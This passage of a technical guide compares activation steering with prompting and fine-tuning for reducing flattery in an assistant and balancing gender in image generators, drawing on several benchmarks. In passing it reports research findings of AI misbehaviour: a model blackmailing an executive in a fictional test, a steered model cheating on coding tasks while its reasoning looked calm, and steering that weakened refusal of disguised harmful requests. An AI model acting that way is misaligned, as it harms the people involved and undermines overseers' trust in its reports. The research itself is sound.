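A good reply that lacks the concept scores 0, the same as gibberish, so a low average could mean either that the edit does nothing or that it breaks the model. The scheme was designed for adding a concept, so to test an edit that reduces flattery, the company would have to reverse the first mark, giving 2 to a reply with no flattery. Its unsteered assistant would then already score well on many messages, so the company should measure the change from that baseline.

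None of the three marks measures whether the reply is correct. The standard instructions tell the judge to rate relevance by topic alone, regardless of how informative the text is, and to rate fluency on its own. A fluent reply without flattery could get full marks even if it misstates the refund policy.

The judges are also only moderately reliable. When five people each scored 30 steered replies, the average correlation between people was 0.57, and the correlation between people and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, was 0.58. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which isn't very well. Fan and colleagues had better results with simpler labels. On 600 replies, their judge agreed with human annotators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of replies, but a consistent bias,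 such as rewarding any mention of a keyword, does not. The company should score a sample by hand and check that the judge ranks the candidate edits in the same order.

### AxBench and the setback for sparse autoencoders

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared steering methods with one another, on small sets of tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using the harmonic-mean score. They steered two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. They had 144 labelled examples for each concept, and they chose each steering strength on one half of the test instructions and scored it on the other.

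They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
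| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. LoReFT learns an edit to the activations at several layers and leaves the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it fits the definition of steering used here, so steering did better in this comparison than their headline finding suggests. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction used both to detect the concept and to produce it.

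Many researchers had hoped that SAE dictionaries would provide ready-made controls for thousands of concepts, so it was disappointing that even a simple difference of means outperformed them. The table also shows again that detecting a concept well does not guarantee steering it well. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score, and the probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering.

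The labels were part of the problem. The 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and these descriptions often identify particular words but miss broader themes. *Steering LLMs?* tested how much this mattered by labelling features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users attach to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For example, a feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and few other posts. The study then kept the features that appeared to influence the output and chose a separate steering strength for each.

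With these changes, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though it still trailed prompting. The original comparison therefore understated what SAEs can do. However, the new procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, whereas AxBench required every method to handle every concept it was given. The result shows that a dictionary contains some good controls, but a company that wants one particular attribute may find no good feature for it in its dictionary.

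*Steering LLMs?* also objects that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how well a method has found a concept inside the model. It matters much less to a company that wants better replies, as the paper accepts.

### A wider comparison: SteerScope

AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a broader test called SteerScope and ran it on the same two Gemma 2 models. They compared 23 methods: 19 that edit activations, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. SteerScope has 15 metrics, with one for concept expression, eleven for side effects, one for transfer to other languages, and two for how much a method depends on its training data.

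The side-effect measures cover language quality, ability and safety. Yang and colleagues express each as the loss relative to the unsteered model, divide it by the length of the measure's scale, and take the average:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ loss / length of scale

A composite of 0.10 means that the model lost an average of ten percentage points of each scale.

An activation method would clearly beat prompting if it expressed the concept more strongly with a smaller composite side effect. None of the 19 methods did so in either model at any strength. A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token, came closest to prompting in concept expression. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

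The next table compares it with prompting and difference of means on 50 concepts. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on a scale of 0 to 2. In each cell, the first number is for English instructions and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
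| 2B, prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 1.03 / 0.98 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 1.18 / 1.13 |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.30 |

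A-PSR beats prompting on the harmonic-mean score in both models. Prompting keeps its advantage only when the other side effects count too, and even then A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly. A company that needs as much of an attribute as possible could reasonably choose A-PSR and accept the extra damage. Difference of means is worse than a prompt in every column, so the company would have no good reason to choose it on these figures.

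In languages other than English, difference of means still expressed the concept, but the replies became much less relevant and, in the smaller model, much less fluent. In that model, difference of means kept only 46% of its overall gain, while prompting kept all of its gain. In the larger model, difference of means kept 88% and prompting kept 95%. An edit that looks fine in English can therefore make replies worse in other languages, even if it still produces its attribute.

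A company might not give the eleven side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues also drew a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws in each model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure dropped to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. A company that cares mainly about one thing, such as accuracy on a particular kind of question, therefore has some chance of finding a method that beats prompting for its purposes.

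The wording of the prompt also matters. A language model wrote the prompts in the table, one for each concept. The other prompting method used one fixed sentence, which told the model to bring in the concept even if it was irrelevant or made no sense. In English, that sentence lowered the larger model's relevance by 0.51, more than either steering method in the table, while the tailored prompts lowered it by 0.04. Someone who compares steering with a careless prompt can easily conclude that steering is better.

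A-PSR also needs data. The table shows its results with 144 labelled examples per concept. In a separate test with 24 examples, its overall gain was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one, compared with 0.79 and 1.06 for prompting. With so few examples, difference of means had an average gain of only 0.03 in the smaller model, less than the typical variation of 0.04 between sets of examples.

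Two features of the design may have disadvantaged steering. First, the single-layer methods all edited layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, even though the best layer varies between attributes. Second, the test required models to add concepts, many of them unrelated to the question, whereas the company wants to remove a habit. Prompting a model not to flatter may work better or worse than prompting it to mention baseball, and neither AxBench nor SteerScope measures this.

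### Fixing the strength in advance

A company can't search for a new steering strength whenever a customer phrases something unusually. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets one strength for each method on separate calibration data and uses it for all later tests. To pass the benchmark's three gates, the method must control the behaviour on ordinary questions, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when the wording or format of the question changes.

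They combined the results for two methods, difference of means and ITI (another way of adding a direction), on multiple-choice questions about refusal in four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate. Only difference of means passed the second gate, and it did so in every model. Only difference of means in Gemma 7B passed the third.

These verdicts sound worse than the numbers behind them. The following table gives the average probability of the desired answer for difference of means:

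| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with a role prompt | Steered, with a new template | Steered, question in Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Steering raised the probability in all four models, but they failed the first gate because it also requires a high final level and consistent effects across questions. The failures at the third gate come from questions in Base64, a code that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. A model guessing between two answers would score near 0.5, as these models did, so they may have been unable to decode the questions with or without steering.

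The third gate also favours weak edits, because it divides the worst score under stress by the score on ordinary questions. Gemma passed with 0.48/0.58 = 0.83, while Llama-2-7B failed with 0.51/0.77 = 0.66, although Llama scored higher in both conditions. A company that uses this test should set a minimum score under stress as well as a minimum ratio.

Other results in the benchmark are more worrying. On questions that test for hallucination, adding a role prompt lowered the steered Llama-2-7B's score from 0.78 to 0.67. A vector found by principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variation, moved that model's score the wrong way even on ordinary questions, from 0.59 to 0.36. Ding and colleagues did not test prompting in the same way, so their results show that steering can be fragile but not that prompting is more reliable.

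### What steering offers that a prompt doesn't

Steering gives the company finer control than a prompt over how strongly the model shows an attribute. The company can write "be slightly less complimentary", but it can't use a prompt to cut flattery by 20% and then adjust the cut to 25%. Steering strength is a continuous number. The attribute doesn't change linearly with it, but the company can measure the effect at different strengths and choose the one it wants. This is useful when too little of an attribute is as bad as too much, as with warmth in replies to complaints.

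Steering can also push an attribute further than a prompt does, as A-PSR did in both Gemma models. In a small experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, combining a prompt with SAE steering changed behaviour more than either did alone, but it also made the text less coherent, which the prompt alone did not do.

The most important advantage of steering is that it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A user may talk a model out of its instructions, or the model may have learned to ignore some of them. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering worked against a system prompt that told the model to lie, and on models that researchers had trained not to confess. AxBench and SteerScope don't measure this advantage because they use cooperative models and harmless requests. But steering has this advantage only if the edit keeps working under deployment conditions,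 including when users try to get around it.

Nearly all the figures above come from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the comparison may differ for larger models. In AxBench, the prompting score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 in the larger one, while difference of means stayed at about 0.24. This suggests that prompting gains more from size, presumably because larger models follow instructions better. In SteerScope, however, A-PSR improved by about as much as prompting did. Two model sizes from one family are too few to show which pattern would hold in a much larger assistant.

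### Choosing between a prompt, steering and fine-tuning

The company should start with a prompt, which takes little work to write or change and did best overall in both large comparisons. It should write several versions for this particular fault and test them on messages that nobody used while writing the prompts.

Steering is worth trying if the best prompt still leaves too much flattery, if customers can argue the assistant out of following the prompt, or if the company needs a level of flattery between two that prompts can produce. With only a few dozen examples, difference of means is the obvious method to try first because it takes so little work, but the company should expect modest results. With a hundred or more, a learned edit such as A-PSR or LoReFT is the better choice. In either case, the company should compare the edit with the best prompt at the same level of flattery, and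 keep the edit only if its replies are better in other respects or the prompt can't reach that level.

Fine-tuning makes sense when the company wants the change in every reply for the foreseeable future and can retest the whole model. It did not beat prompting in these comparisons. In SteerScope, LoRA's overall gain in English was 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.69 in the larger one, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting. But LoRA had only 72 positive examples per concept, and a company with thousands of good replies might do better. Narrow training can also change behaviour in unrelated areas, as it did in the models trained on insecure code.

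In the final test, the company should generate several replies from every candidate to the same unseen messages and count the messages whose replies got clearly worse. It should set a limit on that count before it sees the results, for example one message in twenty, and reject any candidate that exceeds it, however good its average score is.

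## Measuring what else the edit changes

The company's test messages measure flattery, so they may not show whether the edit also made the assistant colder, or less willing to agree with customers who are right. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early search for such side effects in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers picked 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, steered the model with each one, and ran every test each time, even when the test seemed unrelated to the feature.

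At strengths between −5 and 5, all 29 features left the model's scores on two knowledge tests largely intact. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. (The numbers depend on how Anthropic scaled its features, so they don't carry over to other models.)

Steering within the safe range still had unexpected effects. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while the feature for immigration raised it by only 3.9. Steering with two other features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias in all nine categories that Anthropic measured, though the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on the bias test.

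### When a feature fires and what it does

Steering the model toward more "awareness" of gender bias increased its measured bias, and an example in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) helps to explain why. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered several versions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering strength of 5, it wrote "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it drifted into discussing women in elementary teaching. The feature seems to have made the model bring up gender more, which a test of stereotyping can score as bias.

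The feature's label, like most, describes only when the feature fires. Steering with a feature that fires on discussions of prejudice might make a model criticise prejudice, express it or simply mention the group concerned.

The effect can even be the reverse of what the label suggests. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied difference-of-means vectors in the attention heads of three models. Some vectors detected a concept well but suppressed it when added. They did this on average, not just on a few anti-steerable inputs, so reversing their sign made them useful. The team identified these vectors from their effect on later attention heads, without generating any text. Correcting the signs improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. The company should therefore try its flattery vector in both directions before concluding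 that it doesn't work.

Prompts also have side effects. When Durmus replaced a prompt that generally supported abortion rights with one that generally opposed them, anti-abortion answers rose from 12.8% to 83.0%, and anti-immigration answers rose from 16.3% to 51.5%. That is about 0.50 points on immigration for each point on abortion, compared with about 0.43 for steering with the anti-abortion feature. These opinions often appear together in what people write, so part of the effect may reflect what the model learned about people rather than a defect of steering.

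Style prompts can cause similar side effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), telling a model to be an expert made its answers less efficient, apparently because the extra context and qualifications made it harder to find the part that the user could act on. The company should test both the edit and its best prompt for side effects.

### The cross-effect matrix

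Anthropic looked mainly at bias. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects the others in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They used a list of 67 behaviours, such as empathy, initiative and strictness of refusal, and tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each row of their cross-effect matrix is a steered behaviour, and each column is a measured one. The rows include only the behaviours that steering reliably changed, which number 47 to 52 per model.

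To fill in a row, they built a difference-of-means vector and found the range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent. They applied five strengths from that range to 96 prompts and generated four replies at each strength. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline safety questions, because a change in a behaviour is visible only where that behaviour could appear. A separate language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

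For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores *s* at the different strengths α:

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here ᾱ is the average strength. Averaging the slopes over all prompts gives one entry in the matrix. Suppose steering conciseness at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives empathy scores of 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. The slope is −0.1, so empathy falls by 0.4 points across the four-unit range.

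A straight-line fit misses effects that rise and then fall. Scores of 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.0 have a slope of zero, although the behaviour changed. Ong and colleagues found some curvature, but it was usually slight within the coherent range. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives an example where curvature matters. In a fictional test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive over an affair. Moderate steering towards anger made blackmail more common, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only blackmail attempts would make the stronger setting look safer.

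Some slopes differ from zero by chance, so the team compared each average slope with its variation across the *P* prompts:

t = average slope / (standard deviation of slopes / √P)

A large value means the prompts mostly agree. But each model had more than 3,000 entries, and testing each at the usual 5% level would flag over 150 even if steering had no side effects. The team therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter procedure designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the entries it flags, and set all unflagged entries to zero. As a further check, they steered along random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength, which changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

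Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed the test, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. These changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. At one end, the model adds suggestions, examples and background, and at the other it gives short answers to exactly what the user asked. Many side effects are therefore versions of the same change, and the company should check early whether its edit makes replies more or less expansive. Counting words isn't enough for this check, because reply length accounted for at most 19% of the variation. The pattern also explains effects on safety less well. In the two Gemma models, it accounted for roughly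 40% of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with about 70% of squared effects overall.

The scores depend heavily on the judge model. A second model agreed closely with it, but two models can make the same mistakes. One of the researchers also rated replies for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and these ratings matched the judge's well enough to meet the team's own standard on only four. The finding that side effects are common is more reliable than any single score.

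### Why similar directions don't predict side effects

Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. If the flattery vector is nearly perpendicular to the refusal vector, they expect steering flattery to leave refusal unchanged. The matrix casts doubt on this method, because among pairs of behaviours that each affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

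No symmetric score can predict both results, because the similarity of A to B is the same number as the similarity of B to A. Predicting them requires separate information about how an edit pushes the model and how each behaviour shows up in its activations. Here is an invented case with two numbers, in which the readout is the vector that a probe uses to measure the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Readout |
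|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0.6 in either order. Steering towards thoroughness changes the uncertainty readout by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering towards uncertainty changes the thoroughness readout by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. Each vector still increases the behaviour it targets.

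Ong and colleagues turned this idea into a forecast that needs no steered text. They recorded activations from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies per model, both at the layer where they would steer and at a later layer. From these they learned a matrix *W* that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and a probe *r* for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is:

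predicted effect = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

*W* maps the steering vector to the later layer, where the probe is used to predict the vector's effect. In the invented example, *W* leaves vectors unchanged.

Among the tenth of cases where the forecast predicted the largest effects, the predicted sign was correct 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct 50% to 58% of the time. But plain cosine similarity was correct in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the team couldn't distinguish the difference between it and the forecast from chance. Opposite-sign pairs are a minority, so a symmetric score like cosine similarity can still do fairly well overall.

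The forecast was better than cosine similarity at ranking which behaviours would rise or fall. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. This is useful but well below the 0.79 to 0.91 that the team estimated was possible given measurement noise. The forecast flagged a tenth of cases, and these included only about a fifth of the largest real effects. The company could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but not to rule out any tests.

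The size of a side effect depended more on the behaviour measured than on the behaviour steered. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, initiative and the use of examples were repeatedly among the behaviours most affected. A company with a similar model could check these early, whatever it is steering.

### Side effects on safety

An edit that has nothing to do with safety can still weaken it. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much it changed refusal, so safety has to be tested directly. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for this from 18 data sets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgment. They steered three small models on refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, then measured everything else. Their summary score is:

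entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers all data sets outside the steered area. Squaring the changes prevents gains from cancelling losses, but it also hides whether each score rose or fell. The average can also hide a failure concentrated in one data set. It is 0.10 when four data sets each change by 0.10, and also when one changes by 0.20 and the other three don't change.

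Reasoning was barely affected, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviours, which include sycophancy and self-description in human terms. A company that tests only knowledge and reasoning, where side effects were smallest, would therefore miss the largest ones.

The same kind of steering could also have opposite effects on different models. Steering to reduce contradictions with a given text moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Across the hallucination experiments, the shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. A published result for one model is therefore poor evidence of how steering will affect another.

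Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. Applying an edit only to selected inputs usually helped, but one such edit, meant to reduce hallucination, still made Llama more biased and more willing to assist with harmful requests. A small change on ordinary prompts is a sensible first requirement, but it doesn't show that the edit is safe.

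### Three kinds of specificity

An edit is specific if it changes only what it should. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this requirement into three, which can be applied to the flattery edit as follows:

| Kind | What should stay the same | For the flattery edit |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Can the assistant still explain a bill correctly? |
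| Control | Behaviours closely related to the target | Is it still polite, and does it still agree with customers who are right? |
| Robust | Those related behaviours under new or hostile conditions | Is it still polite to an angry customer, in Spanish, after 40 messages? |

Of twelve earlier studies and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control and none tested robustness. They then applied all three tests to edits meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The edits mostly worked. Fluency and general knowledge held up, and the models still refused most requests that were openly harmful. But all four models became less safe when people disguised harmful requests, even when the data used to build the edit included refusals of harmful requests.

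The likely reason is that disguised requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so an edit that makes the model more helpful on harmless requests also affects disguised ones. Reducing flattery is a different task and may not carry the same risk, but the company can't rule the risk out by testing the edit only on ordinary customer messages.

Control specificity may be the hardest for the company to achieve, because flattery is so close to behaviours it wants to keep. In Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, suppressing directions for positive emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher, according to the LessWrong post *The Geometry of Yes*. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined cases where steering harmed answers. Information from neighbouring behaviours, such as conceding a point or overclaiming,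 helped to distinguish these cases from those where steering helped. The edit may therefore also be shifting those behaviours.

### Tests to run before release

No single test covers all of this, so the company could run the following tests on three versions of its assistant: unedited, edited, and unedited with the company's best prompt against flattery.

| Test | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| **Ability:** questions with known answers, including the company's own policies and prices | Changes in tone, opinions or bias |
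| **Neighbouring behaviours:** politeness, sympathy, harshness, and agreement with true and false claims | Neighbours that nobody thought to list |
| **Broad sweep:** a judge model scores a few dozen behaviours at several strengths, on prompts that invite each one | Rare effects, small effects and anything the judge scores badly |
| **Safety and fairness:** refusal of harmful requests, help with harmless ones, bias, truthfulness and political answers | Faults that appear in conversation but not in short test questions |
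| **Changed conditions:** every language served, long chats, angry customers, and specialists who try to get around the rules | Conditions and methods that nobody tried |
| **Whole tasks:** the assistant handles a refund or looks up an order, and staff check the result | Tasks outside the set, and harm that appears only later |
| **Blind reading:** staff compare pairs of replies without knowing which came from the edited model | Problems that leave no trace in the text, and small differences between groups of customers |

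Blind reading needs to be paired with the whole-task test because an edit can change what a model does without changing how it sounds. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model cheated more often, but in some cases its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so someone who read only that reasoning could easily have approved the work.

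The company should keep each test's results separate and set a limit for each test in advance, because in an average, better politeness could offset wrong refund advice. It should also record which kinds of replies changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared edits meant to reduce stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate scores did not show this difference. The company's assistant is fine-tuned, so a better overall score would not be enough to show that the edit worked as intended.

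A test can also come back clean because it covered too few replies. If an edit causes a serious error in 1% of replies, a test of 100 independent replies has a 37% chance of finding none. With 300 replies, that chance falls to about 5%. Large samples therefore matter most for rare but serious faults, such as unsafe advice. For common faults, such as a colder tone, the company can start with fewer replies and add more if the result is close to the limit it set.

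If the edit fails, the company can try one of the more selective edits described earlier, or a lower strength, since Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grow with the intended effect. After either change, the company has to run the whole list again, because a setting that fixes one behaviour may disturb another.

The same applies when the model changes and the edit doesn't. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour and looked for a second, unrelated one. Without a particular round of fine-tuning, the second behaviour never appeared at any layer or strength tested, but after that fine-tuning the same kind of steering produced it. Each condition had only ten questions, but the result is reason enough to repeat the tests whenever the company fine-tunes its assistant.

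## Correcting a skewed attribute in an image generator

Steering also works on image generators. Suppose the company illustrates its help pages with an open text-to-image model. Someone asks it for "a doctor" 100 times, and 80 of the pictures show men. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so 100 pictures are enough to establish a skew. To check a correction, the company would need about 400 pictures to tell an even split from 55% men.

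As with the chat assistant, the company should try a prompt first, here by adding "male" or "female" at random to requests that mention neither. Image models follow these words well. When a prompt stated a gender, *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) found the wrong one in only 0.84% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in none from the larger SDXL. Adding the words at random should therefore give a nearly even split. An internal edit has to offer something more, such as finer control or fewer changes to the rest of the picture. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu et al., 2025) notes that adding "with a big smile" to a prompt can also change a person's hairstyle, pose and identity.

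### Where to make the edit

Researchers developed many of these edits on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture in one pass. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they found a flat boundary in the space of codes separating faces with the attribute from faces without it. They used the direction perpendicular to this boundary as a steering vector for the code. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) found finer controls inside a GAN called StyleGAN. Adjusting a single channel there changes one local region of the picture and disturbs other attributes less than editing the latent code does.

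A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by an encoding of the prompt. Researchers have edited it in three main places:

- **The text encoding.** One edit here affects every later step. Wang and Specia (2024), in *MoESD*, found that gender bias is already present in the text encoder.
- **Cross-attention.** These layers bring the prompt's encoding into the picture at every step.
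- **The bottleneck.** Many diffusion networks squeeze the picture through a narrow middle layer, where some directions correspond to attributes that people can name.

DSAS, like MidSteer, also works on image models.

### Working out the shift

Suppose each picture has a gender score, positive if the doctor looks like a man and negative if the doctor looks like a woman. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.84 and standard deviation 1, 80% are above zero. Subtracting 0.84 from every score moves the mean to zero and gives an even split.

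The shift also changes pictures other than the 30 in every 100 that cross the boundary. Doctors who already looked like women move further in the same direction. The share of pictures within 0.25 of the boundary, where the doctor's gender may look ambiguous, rises from 14% to 20%.

If the gender direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the age direction, moving by −0.84 along it also moves the age score by −0.84 × 0.5 = −0.42. If half the doctors looked older before the edit, only about 34% do afterwards. Such entanglement can come from real correlations. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) gives the example of age and eyeglasses, which are entangled because older people are more likely to wear glasses.

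Shen and colleagues remove the overlap by subtracting it from the direction. With n_g for the gender direction and n_a for the age direction, both of length one, the new direction is

d = n_g − (n_g · n_a)n_a = n_g − 0.5n_a

Moving one unit along *d* changes the age score by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the gender score by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. To move the gender score by −0.84, the step size must therefore grow to 0.84/0.75 = 1.12.

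| Edit | Mean gender score | Mean age score | Men | Older faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| −0.84 along n_g | 0 | −0.42 | 50% | 34% |
| −1.12 along d | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The new direction is shorter than the old one, so the total distance moved rises only from 0.84 to 0.97. The distance grows quickly as the two attribute directions get closer, though. At a cosine of 0.9, it would be 1.93, more than twice the original, and a longer move is more likely to damage the picture. If the two directions coincide, no edit of this kind can separate them. The subtraction also protects only the attributes that someone listed, and it assumes that the scores respond linearly. The company should check the ages in the finished pictures.

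### Two sliders for the text encoding

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, let a user choose the attribute in words:

1. Run a collection of prompts through the image model's text encoder, and train a top-k sparse autoencoder on the activations from one of its later layers.
2. Write a description of the concept, such as "a man", and run it through the text encoder and the autoencoder to get its feature activities z_C.
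3. Decode those features, scale them by a strength λ and add them to the prompt's encoding: x′ = x + W_dec(λz_C).
4. Generate the picture from x′ as usual.

A negative λ removes the concept. These steps don't subtract an opposite concept, so the vector for "a man" may also contain whatever "a man" shares with "a woman", such as the presence of a person. Subtracting the vector for "a woman" would cancel much of the shared part.

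Kim and Ghadiyaram mainly tested the removal of unsafe content. On prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the share with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the autoencoder had been trained on the same prompts. On four sets of prompts written to defeat safeguards, which were not in its training data, the average share fell from 87.1% to 4.3%, compared with 5.8% for the best earlier method that leaves the weights unchanged. Steering raised the time per picture from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds, while that earlier method took 15.62 seconds. When 22 people compared pairs of harmless pictures, they chose steered and unsteered ones about equally often. At high strengths, steering sometimes altered other objects in the picture.

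These results don't show that the method can balance genders, which is harder than removing nudity. Steering too strongly away from nudity does little harm as long as the image stays intact. An even gender split requires the right amount of steering, because too much can turn a set of images showing 80% men into one showing 80% women.

The All-in-One Slider applies the same formula to SDXL's two text encoders. Its autoencoder was trained on 52,000 descriptions covering 52 facial attributes. Unlike earlier sliders, which needed separate training for each attribute, it can also change attributes outside its training set, such as apparent race. Ye and colleagues compared it with two earlier sliders. In each cell below, the first number is a vision-language model's average score for following the edit, preserving identity and looking natural. The second is a face-recognition score for how well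 the edit preserved the person's identity.

| Edit | All-in-One Slider | AttributeControl | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4.05 / 0.72 | 4.04 / 0.60 | 3.79 / 0.43 |
| Smile | 4.26 / 0.64 | 4.40 / 0.70 | 4.14 / 0.50 |
| Makeup | 4.29 / 0.74 | 4.27 / 0.60 | 4.54 / 0.65 |
| Older and smile | 4.21 / 0.69 | 3.67 / 0.38 | 4.15 / 0.50 |
| Older and makeup | 4.43 / 0.63 | 4.06 / 0.63 | 3.80 / 0.52 |
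| Smile and makeup | 4.30 / 0.64 | 4.25 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 0.48 |

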